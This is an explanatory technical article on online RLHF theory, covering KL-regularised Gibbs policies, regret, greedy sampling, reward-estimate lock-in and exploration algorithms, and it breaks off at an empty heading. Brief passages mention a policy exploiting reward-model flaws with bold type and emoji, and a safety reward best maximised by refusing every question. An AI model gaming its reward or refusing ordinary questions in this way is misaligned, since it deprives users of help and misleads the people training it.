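# Online RLHF with KL-regularised greedy updates: regret, exploration and persistent errors in the reward estimate

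## The learning loop, the KL-regularised policy and the meaning of regret

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, usually a language model, on people's judgements of its answers. Most people find it easier to compare two answers than to give one an absolute score, so the data typically consist of pairs of answers with a record of which one somebody preferred. A developer uses these choices to fit a reward model, which scores any response to any prompt, and then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all used the method for their chatbots.

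In offline RLHF, the developer collects human comparisons once and trains on that fixed set. In online RLHF, the model keeps writing new responses during training, people compare them, and the developer uses the new comparisons to train the next version. The responses people compare therefore depend on the reward model's current scores. If the reward model underrates some kind of response, the language model will seldom write one, so people will seldom have a chance to correct the score and the error can persist (lock-in). Many online learning algorithms guard against this by deliberately trying uncertain options. The simplest version of online RLHF does not, and theorists disagree about whether it needs to.

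### One round of the loop

Theorists usually model the problem as a contextual bandit, in which a learner repeatedly sees a context, picks an action and gets feedback on it, and the action has no influence on which context comes next. Here the context is a prompt x and the action is a response a. A policy π assigns to every prompt a probability distribution over responses, and a language model is a policy in this sense. The learner starts from a fixed reference policy π₀, normally the language model as it stands after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, describes a loop whose rounds run like this:

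1. A prompt x arrives at random from a fixed distribution of prompts.
2. The current policy πₜ produces two responses to it, independently of each other.
3. A person chooses the better one.
4. The learner adds this comparison to all the earlier ones and refits the reward model to the whole collection.
5. The learner computes a new policy from the refitted reward model and π₀, and uses it in the next round.

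The computation in step 5 always starts from π₀, not πₜ. The policy of round 1,000 therefore depends on the 999 policies before it only through the comparisons collected with them.

Step 2 varies between papers. Kang takes the loop from *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), but in that paper's algorithm only one of the two responses comes from πₜ. The other comes from the reference model π₀, whose output therefore keeps entering the data however far πₜ moves away from it. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* by Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) also mentions "iterative" methods used in practice, which collect a large batch of pairs from each policy and update it less often.

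Step 3 calls for a model of how people choose. Most of the theory uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every response has a true reward R⋆(x, a) and that

P(a¹ preferred to a²) = exp R⋆(x, a¹) / [exp R⋆(x, a¹) + exp R⋆(x, a²)] = σ(R⋆(x, a¹) − R⋆(x, a²)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Equal rewards make the choice a coin toss, a gap of 1 gives the better response a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Wu and colleagues restrict rewards to the range from 0 to 1, so in their setting even the worst possible response beats the best one in about 27 comparisons out of 100. A single choice carries little information, and the learner has to rely on many.

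The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding ten points to the reward of every response to a given prompt would not change anyone's choices, so no number of comparisons can show whether the reward model is ten points too high on that prompt. Kang proves that this error is harmless, because the shift also leaves the learner's policy and its ranking of responses unchanged.

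In step 4 the learner fits a reward function by maximum likelihood. It selects the function from a candidate class that makes the recorded choices most probable, by maximising the sum of log σ(reward of the chosen response − reward of the rejected one) over all comparisons so far. Nearly all guarantees in this literature rely on realisability, the assumption that the true reward function R⋆ belongs to the candidate class. Without it, the best fit is only the best approximation for the pairs in the data, and a different set of pairs could produce a different best fit. Wu and colleagues also assume the class is finite, though they note that a standard argument extends their results to infinite classes.

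The Bradley–Terry model excludes circular preferences. If A has a higher reward than B, and B than C, then A must beat C more often than not. A general preference model replaces the reward with the probability P⋆(x, a¹, a²) that people prefer a¹ to a² given x. It requires only that P⋆(x, a¹, a²) and P⋆(x, a², a¹) add up to 1, so it allows a group of annotators to favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

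### The objective and the Gibbs policy

The reward is fitted to people's comparisons, which cover a tiny part of what a language model can write, and a learner that simply maximised it would exploit its flaws. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a policy that fills its answers with bold type and emoji because the learned reward favours them. Maximising even an accurate reward can lead to extreme, unwanted behaviour. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) points out that the surest way to maximise a reward for safety is to refuse every question.

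The usual remedy is a penalty for leaving the reference policy. The learner's aim becomes the KL-regularised objective

J(π) = E[R⋆(x, a)] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π₀),

with the expectation over prompts and over responses drawn from π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) over the same draws. It is zero when the two policies agree and becomes large when π often produces responses that π₀ makes rare. The regularisation parameter η sets the exchange rate between reward and distance: the penalty has weight 1/η, so a small η means a strict penalty.

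For any reward function R, one policy maximises this kind of objective, and it has a closed form:

π_R(a|x) = π₀(a|x) · exp(η R(x, a)) / Z_R(x).

The Gibbs policy of R multiplies each reference probability π₀(a|x) by exp(η R(x, a)), then divides by Z_R(x), the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If one response has a reward one point higher than another, its odds against the other are e^η times what they were under π₀.

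As η falls towards zero, the factors all approach 1 and the policy returns to π₀, so the learner's responses hardly reflect human feedback. As η grows, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring response among those π₀ can produce, since multiplying a probability of zero leaves zero. Xiong and colleagues illustrate the second extreme with a reference distribution made of several clusters in the plane and a reward equal to the horizontal coordinate. With a strong penalty, the clusters keep their shape and shift slightly to the right. As the penalty weakens, the probability mass moves right without limit and the original structure disappears.

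Notation varies between papers, and a reader who misses this will read some results backwards. Here, η is the inverse of the penalty's weight, as it is for Kang, for Wu and colleagues, and for Zhao and colleagues. Xie and colleagues write β for the weight itself, so β = 1/η and their small-β regime is the large-η regime. For example, a β of 0.1 corresponds to an η of 10, and a quantity that grows like exp(1/β) grows like exp(η). Xiong and colleagues use η for the weight, so their η is the inverse of the one used here.

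The theory treats steps 4 and 5 as exact. Zhao and colleagues (2024) assume one oracle that returns the maximum-likelihood reward and another that returns its Gibbs policy. In practice, a language model has too many possible responses to compute the sum Z_R(x), so developers approximate the Gibbs policy by rejection sampling (drawing from π₀ and discarding most of the low-scoring responses) or with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO.

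### Greedy sampling and online DPO

The learner does not know R⋆. In greedy sampling, it substitutes its current estimate R̂ for R⋆ and draws its responses from the resulting Gibbs policy. The responses are still random, whereas in most writing on bandits a greedy learner always picks the single action with the highest estimated reward. Wu and colleagues show that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, a Gibbs policy gives each response between e^(−η) and e^η times its reference probability. At η = 1, a response therefore keeps at least about 37 per cent of its probability under π₀, however low its score.

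The procedure is greedy because it makes no allowance for uncertainty. An optimistic learner adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses it has little data on, so it produces them more often than it would from the estimate alone. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents an optimistic algorithm whose policy has the same Gibbs form, with the estimate plus a bonus in the exponent. Setting the bonus to zero gives the greedy policy.

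The same update also exists in a version with no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the Gibbs formula in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

R(x, a) = (1/η) · log(π_R(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) + (1/η) · log Z_R(x),

and the last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference that the Bradley–Terry model needs. The learner can therefore write the likelihood of people's choices directly in terms of the policy's own probabilities and fit the policy to the comparisons in one step. Online DPO repeats this after each new comparison. Kang proves that its loss equals the reward-model loss on every possible record of comparisons, so that the two methods pass through identical policies if both optimise exactly, over matching classes, and break ties in the same way. The proof does not cover approximate training, where the two can come apart.

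### What the learner loses in a round

The Gibbs policy π⋆ of the true reward R⋆ maximises the KL-regularised objective J. In round t, the learner's policy πₜ falls short of this maximum by J(π⋆) − J(πₜ), and KL-regularised regret is the sum of these shortfalls over T rounds. Regret is used for analysis and can't be computed during training, because it depends on the unknown R⋆.

In each round of Wu and colleagues' algorithm, the person also reads a response from π₀, which this regret does not count. Including it would make the total grow in proportion to T for any learner, because π₀ falls short of π⋆ by the same amount every round. The regret therefore measures the quality of the policy the learner has built, not the quality of all the responses shown to collect its data.

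Under a general preference model there may be no best response, so Wu and colleagues define the target through a game between two policies. Each policy maximises its chance of producing the preferred response, minus a KL penalty for moving away from π₀. The game has a unique equilibrium, in which both sides play the same policy. This policy again has the Gibbs form, with the reward of a response replaced by its chance of beating a response from the equilibrium policy. A learner's shortfall is the difference between the value of the game and the value its policy achieves against the opponent that does best against it.

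With a reward, the shortfall has an exact and rather simple expression. Take a single prompt and drop x from the notation. The Gibbs formula for π⋆ gives R⋆(a) = (1/η) log(π⋆(a)/π₀(a)) + (1/η) log Z⋆, where Z⋆ is its normalising sum. Substitute this into the objective for an arbitrary policy π. The two logarithms that contain π₀ cancel, and what remains is

J(π) = (1/η) log Z⋆ − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π⋆).

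The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π = π⋆. Subtracting J(π) from J(π⋆) leaves

J(π⋆) − J(π) = (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π⋆),

and averaging over prompts gives the general case. One round's regret is the divergence from the learner's policy to the optimal one, divided by η. The optimal policy keeps some probability on inferior responses, and the learner loses by giving them less than π⋆ does as well as by giving them more.

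### Why small reward errors cost so little

The identity leads from errors in the reward to regret. Write Δ(a) = R̂(a) − R⋆(a) for the error on each response, and π̂ for the learner's policy. Since π̂ is proportional to π⋆ · exp(ηΔ), the identity becomes

regret = E_π̂[Δ] − (1/η) · log E_π⋆[exp(ηΔ)].

For small errors, the first term is about E_π⋆[Δ] + η · Var_π⋆(Δ). The second, before the minus sign, is about E_π⋆[Δ] + (η/2) · Var_π⋆(Δ). The average error appears in both and cancels, which leaves

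regret ≈ (η/2) · Var_π⋆(Δ).

Variance is quadratic in the errors, so halving every error cuts the regret to about a quarter. An error that is the same for every response has no variance and adds no regret, which is appropriate because people's choices could never reveal it.

Wu and colleagues prove an exact version that holds for errors of any size. The regret equals γη times the variance of Δ under the Gibbs policy of a reward between R̂ and R⋆, for some γ between 0 and 1. The regret is therefore at most η times the average squared error under that policy. The proof adapts an argument from the 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues, where the printed equality lacks the factor γ. The upper bound is the same in both papers.

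Suppose there are two responses with rewards 1 and 0, π₀ gives each a probability of one half, and η = 2. If the estimated reward gap is g, the Gibbs policy produces the better response with probability σ(2g), which is also the policy's expected reward because the rewards are 1 and 0.

| Estimated gap | Expected reward | KL penalty | Objective | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (correct) | 0.8808 | 0.1639 | 0.7169 | 0 |
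| 0.8 | 0.8320 | 0.1202 | 0.7118 | 0.0051 |
| 0.6 | 0.7685 | 0.0760 | 0.6925 | 0.0244 |
| 0 | 0.5000 | 0 | 0.5000 | 0.2169 |
| −1.0 | 0.1192 | 0.1639 | −0.0447 | 0.7616 |

A learner that underestimates the gap by 0.2 loses about 0.005 a round. Doubling the error to 0.4 raises the loss to about 0.024, or 4.8 times as much. The factor exceeds four because an underestimate brings the two responses' probabilities closer together, which increases the variance of the error. Overestimating the gap by 0.2 moves the probabilities further apart, so the loss is only 0.0034. Both underestimates still rank the right response first, so they would produce no regret under the temperature-zero definition that Kang proposes, which counts only the reward lost by taking the top-ranked response.

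The KL penalty gives the objective a smooth peak at π⋆, so small errors in the reward estimate lower the objective very little. Earlier analyses did not use this. According to Zhao and colleagues, they bounded the shortfall by the average absolute error of the reward estimate, much as one would for a learner with no penalty. The new analysis uses the squared error instead. With n comparisons that cover the relevant responses well, the absolute error is of order 1/√n and the squared error is of order 1/n. Bringing the shortfall below a small ε therefore takes about 1/ε² comparisons under the earlier analyses and about 1/ε under the new one.

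### How regret grows

Results in this field usually state how total regret grows with the number of rounds T. Linear growth means that the learner does not improve. In the example above, a learner whose estimated gap stayed at 0 would lose 0.217 in every round, or 217 over a thousand rounds. Xie and colleagues construct a problem with two responses in which online DPO can fail to improve for a very long time. With constant probability, its shortfall is at least 1/8 in every round up to round ½ · exp(η/8).

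If the shortfall in round t is of order 1/√t, the total grows like √T. The average loss then goes to zero, but cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. This is the classical rate for bandits without a penalty, and no algorithm can beat it uniformly over all such problems. If the shortfall is of order 1/t, the total grows only like log T, and cutting the average loss to a tenth takes little more than ten times as many rounds. With all constants set to 1, the totals after a million rounds are a million for linear growth, a thousand for the square root and about 14 for the logarithm. However, a logarithmic bound with a constant factor of a million puts no useful limit on the total loss over the first million rounds.

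The quadratic relation makes logarithmic regret possible. If the reward estimate's absolute error shrinks like 1/√t, a bound that sums the squared errors grows like log T, whereas one that sums the absolute errors grows like √T. Zhao and colleagues obtained the first logarithmic bound for the online problem this way in 2025, for an optimistic learner that observes noisy rewards directly instead of choices between pairs. The quadratic relation holds for every reward estimate, but the 1/√t rate depends on the data. It fails if the learner's policy seldom produces the responses for which its reward estimate is wrong.

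## The case that greedy updates stay on a wrong reward estimate

The worry about greedy learners predates RLHF and comes from the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which there are no contexts and the actions are called arms. The learner observes a noisy reward only for the arm it picks. A greedy learner always picks the arm with the highest average reward so far.

### Greedy failure in ordinary bandits

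Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and both give 0 otherwise. A greedy learner starts by trying each arm once. If A gives 0 and B gives 1, the learner continues with B. Later zeros lower B's average, but it never reaches 0 because it includes the first success. A's average remains at 0 because the learner never tries A again. These first two outcomes occur with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the learner then loses 0.1 in expected reward every round it chooses B. Expected regret therefore grows by at least 0.02 a round, whereas standard exploring algorithms keep total expected regret over T rounds to the order of log T.

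More initial data make this accident unlikely. After 100 trials of each arm, A would have to fail 100 times in a row. But Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, prove that greedy learners fail much more often than this calculation suggests. They study customers who read all earlier reviews and then buy whichever of two products looks better, so that together the customers act as a greedy algorithm. Each product starts with N₀ reviews. If the true difference in quality is smaller than about 1/√N₀, the probability that no customer ever buys the better product is at least of order 1/√N₀. With 100 initial reviews, this lower bound is about 1/10 times a constant that the proof does not specify. For larger differences, the guaranteed probability falls exponentially in N₀ times the squared difference, because the initial reviews then usually reveal the better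 product.

Banihashem and colleagues also consider mildly optimistic customers, who raise their estimate of each product by a fixed number of standard errors. Using more standard errors can make failure less likely, but if that number stays fixed as the number of customers grows, some probability of failure remains and regret is still linear in T.

### Decoys and partial identifiability

These results assume that trying one arm reveals nothing about another, but in a reward model, a comparison between two responses can change the scores of many others. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, show when such links prevent a greedy learner from failing. Their learner is given a finite class of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. In each round, it fits a function from this class by least squares and picks the arm with the highest predicted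 reward.

Whether greedy updates can stay on a wrong reward estimate depends on whether the true reward function has a decoy. A decoy is another function in the class whose best arm is suboptimal under the true function but has exactly the mean reward that the decoy predicts. A learner that has settled on the decoy plays this arm and receives, on average, the reward it predicted, so the new data don't contradict its estimate.

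If there is no decoy, the problem has a property that Slivkins and colleagues call self-identifiability, which means that knowing the true mean reward of an inferior arm is enough to tell that the arm is inferior. This is only partial identifiability, because the learner may still be unable to work out the rest of the reward function. As a simple case of self-identifiability, suppose the mean rewards of two arms are known to add up to 1. A learner that keeps playing an arm with a mean of 0.4 will eventually estimate that mean accurately, and can then infer that the other arm has a mean of 0.6.

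The characterisation covers every problem with a finite class. Under self-identifiability, greedy regret grows at most logarithmically, whatever the initial data. If a decoy exists and the learner starts with one sample of each arm, then with positive probability it plays the decoy's arm in every later round, so expected regret is linear. In the proof, this happens when the initial samples of the other arms are close to the decoy's predictions and the running average of rewards from the decoy's arm always stays close to that arm's true mean, because the decoy then remains the best fit to the data.

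Slivkins and colleagues give linear bandits as one example of failure. Suppose each arm has two features, each equal to 1 or −1, and its mean reward is the weighted sum of the features. If the true weights are 1 and 0.25, the best arm is (1, 1), with a mean reward of 1.25, while (1, −1) has a mean reward of 0.75. A learner that estimates the weights as 0.5 and −0.25 ranks (1, −1) first and correctly predicts its mean reward of 0.75. Playing this arm forever only confirms that the first weight minus the second is 0.75, which holds for both the true and the estimated weights. Slivkins and colleagues find decoys for almost all linear bandits when they restrict the weights to a finite grid.

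A greedy learner can succeed in a linear contextual bandit, where every arm's features change from round to round. Suppose each arm's possible feature vectors span all dimensions and vary independently of the other arms' vectors. Then any policy, however bad, eventually chooses arms with features in every direction, and their mean rewards determine all the weights. No decoy can exist, so the greedy learner succeeds. The argument holds even if the features vary only slightly.

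Failure therefore seems normal without contexts, and *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) also describes it as typical for multi-armed bandits. But the guaranteed probability of failure can be extremely small. The lower bound of Slivkins and colleagues is exponential in −K/Γ², where K is the number of arms and Γ is the smallest nonzero difference, on any arm, between the decoy's prediction and another candidate's. With ten arms and a difference of 0.1, the exponent is of order −1,000. Regret is still linear in such a problem, but its slope is so small that it might never matter. The bound of order 1/√N₀ for two unrelated arms with similar rewards is a much stronger reason for concern in practice.

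Prompts in RLHF vary a great deal, which should help a greedy learner. But Slivkins and colleagues find that varied contexts are not enough when the only known structure is that similar context–arm pairs have similar rewards. To succeed, the learner seems to need a parametric reward function that lets it draw precise conclusions about arms far from those it has tried. It is unclear how closely a neural reward model meets this condition. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to RLHF, because its learner observes rewards and always plays the top-ranked arm, while an RLHF learner observes only choices and samples its responses.

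### How a low estimate protects itself in RLHF

Greedy sampling can begin to lock in a wrong reward estimate when a good response happens to lose a few early comparisons. The Gibbs policy then produces that response less often, so people compare it less often, and the next fit of the reward model has hardly any new evidence that could raise the response's score.

The strength of this effect depends on η. Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, and π₀ produces each half of the time. A's true reward is 0.5 higher than B's, so people prefer A in 62 per cent of direct comparisons, but the reward model wrongly scores A 0.5 below B. The Gibbs policy then produces A with probability p = σ(−η/2).

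Both responses in a pair come from this policy, as in online DPO and in the loop that Kang analyses. A pair of two As or two Bs teaches the learner nothing, because every reward function predicts a coin toss between equal responses. Only a mixed pair can correct the estimate. It comes up with probability 2p(1 − p), and the average wait for one is

1/[2p(1 − p)] = 1 + (e^(η/2) + e^(−η/2))/2 rounds.

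| η | Chance of producing A | Chance of a mixed pair | Average wait (rounds) | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.378 | 0.470 | 2.1 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 7.1 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.0067 | 0.013 | 75 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.000045 | 0.000091 | 11,014 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.0000003 | 0.0000006 | 1.6 million | 0.50 |

With η = 1, the error barely affects which data the learner collects. It still compares A with B in almost half of the rounds, so the mistake should not last long. With η = 20, the learner goes about 11,000 rounds before it first compares A with B. It loses 0.5 a round during that time, or about 5,500 in total.

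One more comparison may not correct the estimate and can even make it worse. Suppose the estimate is wrong because A won only 3 of 8 comparisons with B. A response that people prefer 62 per cent of the time wins 3 or fewer of 8 comparisons in about one case in seven. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward difference is the logarithm of wins over losses, here log(3/5) or about −0.51. At η = 20, the ninth comparison takes about 13,700 rounds on average. If A wins it, the estimate rises to log(4/5), about −0.22, and the next mixed pair follows after 44 rounds on average. If A loses, the estimate falls to log(3/6), about −0.69, and the average wait becomes 524,000 rounds.

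A learner that starts with no comparisons is even more vulnerable to this error. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, as Wu and colleagues assume, so no difference can exceed 1. After a single mixed comparison, the maximum-likelihood estimate is the largest difference the class allows in favour of the winner. If A loses, which has a 38 per cent chance, the estimate is −1. One later win for A would bring the record to 1–1 and the estimate to 0, but at η = 20 the learner would wait 243 million rounds on average for the next mixed pair. This is close to the bandit example in which the learner abandons an arm after one unlucky trial. A developer can avoid this by collecting a large batch of comparisons from π₀ before the first update. After 100 mixed comparisons, A is behind in less than 1 per cent of cases.

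Mixed pairs are just as rare when the learner is right. If the estimated difference were +0.5 instead of −0.5, the policy at η = 20 would almost always produce A, and the wait for a mixed pair would again be about 11,000 rounds. This does no harm, since A is the better response. But in either case, a developer who saw only recent pairs would find the same response repeated in almost all of them, and could not tell from them whether the policy had settled on the better one.

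A real language model has far more than two possible responses, so A and B would stand for kinds of response, such as answers that admit uncertainty (A) and answers that do not (B). Comparisons within one kind give little information about the difference between the kinds unless the reward model connects them. For example, the reward model might learn from other prompts that people like admissions of uncertainty, and then raise A's score without any new comparison between A and B. The two-response calculation covers only the case without this transfer.

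### A reference policy that hides the better response

In the example above, π₀ produces A often, and A becomes rare only once its estimated reward is too low. Xie and colleagues prove a formal lower bound for online DPO using a different construction, in which the better response is rare from the beginning and the learner never forms an estimate of its reward.

The example has one prompt and two responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward ½. The reference policy π₀ produces A with probability ε = exp(−η/8), which is about 0.2 per cent at η = 50 and about 4 in a million at η = 100. The learner can choose only π₀ or the optimal policy π⋆. Realisability holds because π⋆ is a candidate, so a misspecified policy class cannot explain the failure.

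Training starts with π₀. Both responses are B with probability (1 − ε)², which is at least 1 − 2ε. Under either candidate policy, people are equally likely to choose either of two Bs, so π₀ and π⋆ fit this comparison equally well. Xie and colleagues break the tie in favour of π₀. The next round therefore starts from the same position, and this repeats until A is sampled. The probability that A is not sampled in T rounds is at least (1 − 2ε)^T, which is about 37 per cent or more for T up to 1/(2ε) = ½ · exp(η/8).

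The learner uses the reference policy π₀ all this time, and the last step of the proof bounds how far its objective falls below the optimum. Always producing A would earn a reward of 1 and incur a KL penalty of (1/η) · log(1/ε), which equals 1/8 by the choice of ε. The optimal policy does at least as well, so its objective is at least 7/8. The reference policy incurs no penalty and earns ½ + ε/2. Since ε is at most ½, the shortfall is at least 1/8. This bound is loose for large η, where ε is close to zero and the shortfall is nearly 3/8.

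In terms of η, the proposition requires η to be above about 11.5. It guarantees a delay of about 6 rounds at η = 20, 259 rounds at η = 50 and 134,000 rounds at η = 100. Xie and colleagues conclude that online DPO needs a number of samples exponential in η, and use the result to motivate XPO, a version of online DPO with an exploration bonus.

The delay is exponential in η because the reference policy in the proof is bad and gets worse as η grows. If π₀ instead produced A 1 per cent of the time, A would first appear after about 50 rounds on average, whether η was 50 or 100. It would then almost always be compared with B, and people would prefer it 62 per cent of the time. One such win is enough to make π⋆ the better fit. The proposition therefore shows that any guarantee for online DPO that covers all reference policies must allow for exponentially long delays, but not that the delay grows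 exponentially for the reference policy a particular developer has.

The result also depends on the tie-breaking rule. A learner that broke the first tie in favour of π⋆ would behave optimally at once, and one that broke ties at random would also find π⋆ quickly. This makes the two-policy class look rather artificial, but the rule is reasonable. Without evidence, there is no reason to move the learner from its starting point, and in Kang's version of the loop the initial reward estimate is zero for every response, which gives π₀. In a realistic class, many other policies would also fit the uninformative data as well as π₀ does, and most of them would be worse.

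Xie and colleagues point out that this failure differs from a better-known complaint about offline DPO, that it trains on responses the current model would not write. Online DPO trains on the current model's responses and still fails here, because those responses never include A. The same lower bound holds for offline DPO and for iterative DPO with large batches. Taking one response of each pair from π₀ would not help either, because both already come from π₀.

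The shortfall is constant only up to round ½ · exp(η/8), with a probability well below 1, and for a reference policy built for the purpose. Later work sometimes cites the result without these limits. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) describes it as a constant lower bound on the shortfall for methods that draw both responses from one policy, and concludes that online RLHF needs some kind of exploration.

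### Permanent lock-in and very long delays

In each round, a greedy learner in an ordinary bandit plays one arm and gives all others zero probability, so it can keep playing a worse arm forever. Bandit theorists call this incomplete learning when, with positive probability, the learner tries the best arm only finitely many times.

Greedy sampling in RLHF does not stay on a wrong reward estimate permanently, at least when the learner fits and updates exactly. With bounded rewards, the Gibbs policy always gives each response at least a fixed fraction of its probability under π₀, so it keeps sampling every response that π₀ can produce. A decoy in the sense of Slivkins and colleagues cannot exist here, because it would have to predict people's choices correctly for every pair of responses that π₀ can produce. A reward function that does so has all the reward differences between those responses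 right and leads to the optimal policy. The learner never sees responses that π₀ cannot produce, but π⋆ never produces them either, so their absence adds nothing to KL-regularised regret.

Kang turns this argument into a bound. Under assumptions that include a clear margin between the best and second-best response in every candidate reward function, the expected temperature-zero regret of greedy online RLHF stays below a fixed limit however long training lasts. This rules out any positive probability of ranking the wrong response first forever, because expected regret would then grow without limit. But the limit can be enormous. For pairwise comparisons it contains the factor e^(8ηB), where B is the largest absolute reward after shifting rewards so that π₀ earns zero on average. With two equally likely responses and a maximum difference of 1, B is ½ and the factor is e^(4η), which is about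 55 at η = 1 and 5 × 10³⁴ at η = 20. At large η the bound therefore allows very large regret, though the actual regret may be far lower.

The delay has two sources, which multiply. If π₀ produces a response with probability q and the reward model puts it g points behind its only rival, the average wait for a mixed pair is roughly

(1 − q)/(2q) · exp(ηg)

when the current policy seldom produces the response. The construction of Xie and colleagues has g = 0 and a tiny q, so the whole delay comes from the reference policy. In the example with a uniform reference, q is ½ and the delay comes from the wrong estimate. Moderate values of both already add up to a long wait. A response with a reference probability of 1 per cent and an estimated deficit of 0.5 takes about 7,300 rounds to appear in a mixed pair at η = 10, compared with 75 if π₀ produced it half of the time.

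This also explains why the exponential delay does not contradict a logarithmic regret bound for greedy sampling, such as the one Wu and colleagues prove. The logarithmic bound holds for a fixed η and π₀ as the number of rounds grows, whereas the lower bound for online DPO fixes the number of rounds first and then allows η and π₀ to be chosen so that the learner does badly. Keeping the learner at least 1/8 below the optimum for a million rounds, with a probability of about 37 per cent, requires an η of about 116 and a reference policy that produces the better response once in two million draws. The same learner would recover after enough further rounds.

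That recovery is useful only if the developer can afford enough comparisons. In the example with a uniform reference and η = 30, a mixed pair comes up on average once in 1.6 million rounds, counting only rounds with this prompt or with prompts that the reward model treats in the same way. A developer who pays for 100,000 such rounds has about a 6 per cent chance of collecting even one comparison between A and B.

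## Algorithms that explore on purpose, and how their bonuses can fail

The usual way to avoid such waits is optimism, which gives uncertain responses a bonus that greedy sampling does not. An optimistic learner considers every reward function that fits its data reasonably well, and scores each response by the highest reward that any of them gives it. The bonus is the gap between this score and the ordinary reward estimate. Xie and colleagues explain why acting on these scores helps whether or not a response is as good as hoped. If it is, the learner has found a good response, and if it isn't, the feedback lowers the score. A good response that lost a few early comparisons therefore keeps a large bonus until the learner has tested it properly.

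### The eluder dimension

Exploration adds regret because many responses with uncertain rewards turn out to be bad. The added regret stays low if the learner soon has nothing left to be uncertain about. The eluder dimension measures how soon that happens.

Suppose the reward of a response is θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂, where φ₁ measures how polite the response is and φ₂ measures how detailed it is. The learner has to estimate the weights θ₁ and θ₂. For simplicity, it observes noisy rewards directly. Response P has features (1, 0) and response Q has features (0, 1). Observing P a thousand times gives a precise estimate of θ₁ but no information about θ₂, so the reward of Q remains as uncertain as before.

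Zhao and colleagues define the uncertainty of a response a to a prompt x as

U(x, a) = max |R₁(x, a) − R₂(x, a)| / √(λ + Σᵢ (R₁(xᵢ, aᵢ) − R₂(xᵢ, aᵢ))²).

The maximum is over all pairs of candidate reward functions, the sum is over the data so far, and λ is a small positive constant. U is large when two candidates nearly agree on everything the learner has observed but disagree about the new response. In the linear example, with constants chosen to keep the numbers simple, U² for P is 1/(1 + n) after n observations of P, and the same formula holds for Q with observations of Q. After 99 observations of P and none of Q, U² is 0.01 for P and 1 for Q. For an equally polite and detailed response, with features (0.71, 0.71), U² is the average of the two, about 0.5.

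If the learner observes P repeatedly, the values of U² are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and their sum grows only logarithmically. Over a million rounds split evenly between P and Q, the total is about 27. The eluder dimension is the largest total that any sequence of prompts and responses could produce, with each round counting for at most 1. For a linear reward with d features, it is of order d·log T. This definition accounts for the size of each surprise, whereas an older one counts only how often a surprise exceeds some threshold.

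The eluder dimension is useful only if the reward model generalises. A class that treats every response separately behaves like a linear class with one feature per response, so its eluder dimension is at least the number of responses, provided there are enough rounds to try them all.

### A second policy that seeks uncertainty

With comparisons in place of numerical rewards, only differences between features matter. Comparing P with Q tells the learner about θ₁ − θ₂, and comparing two responses with the same features tells it nothing. The learner therefore has to choose an informative pair, and Xiong and colleagues built their 2023 algorithm around this choice. They assume a linear reward and collect comparisons in batches. For each batch:

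1. The main policy is the Gibbs policy of the current maximum-likelihood reward, as in greedy sampling.
2. The algorithm looks for a second policy, the "enhancer", whose average features differ from the main policy's in a direction that past comparisons have covered poorly.
3. For each prompt, a person compares one response from the main policy with one from the enhancer.

The enhancer may differ from the main policy only as much as the expected information justifies. Its KL divergence from the main policy, divided by η, must not exceed the uncertainty about the reward difference between the two policies.

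This rule removes the wait in the earlier lock-in example. In that example, the better response A has an estimated deficit of 0.5, and at η = 20 the main policy produces it with probability 0.000045. An enhancer that always produced A would have a KL divergence of log(1/0.000045), or about 10, from the main policy. Dividing this by η gives 0.5, the same as the estimated deficit. The rule therefore allows this enhancer as long as the margin of error on the reward difference is at least 0.5, meaning that A could still be as good as B given the data. The learner then compares A with B in practically every round instead of once in 11,000. A larger η doesn't change this, because the divergence grows in proportion to η, so their ratio stays the same.

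Xiong and colleagues prove that the main policy from at least one batch comes within ε of the optimum after about d²/ε² comparisons, times a factor that grows quickly with the size of the rewards. The number of batches depends only on d and is roughly 650 for 100 features, so a developer who wants more accuracy needs larger batches rather than more of them. The guarantee doesn't require an initial dataset with good coverage, but it doesn't cover the quality of the enhancer's responses.

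Reaching accuracy ε after about 1/ε² comparisons corresponds to total regret of order √T, the rate that Zhao and colleagues attribute to this work. The proof does not use the quadratic relation between reward errors and regret.

The main obstacle in practice is computing the uncertainty. A linear model needs only a matrix of past feature differences, but no formula exists for a neural network. Xiong and colleagues list the substitutes developers have used for the enhancer: an earlier or later checkpoint of the same model (Anthropic, for Claude), a different sampling temperature (Meta, for LLaMA 2), or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the main policy and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward.

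These substitutes make the second response different without making it informative. In the lock-in example, best-of-n would keep A only if all n draws were A, because the reward model scores A below B. The enhancer would therefore almost always produce B, and mixed pairs would be about half as frequent as under plain greedy sampling.

### One extra term in the DPO loss

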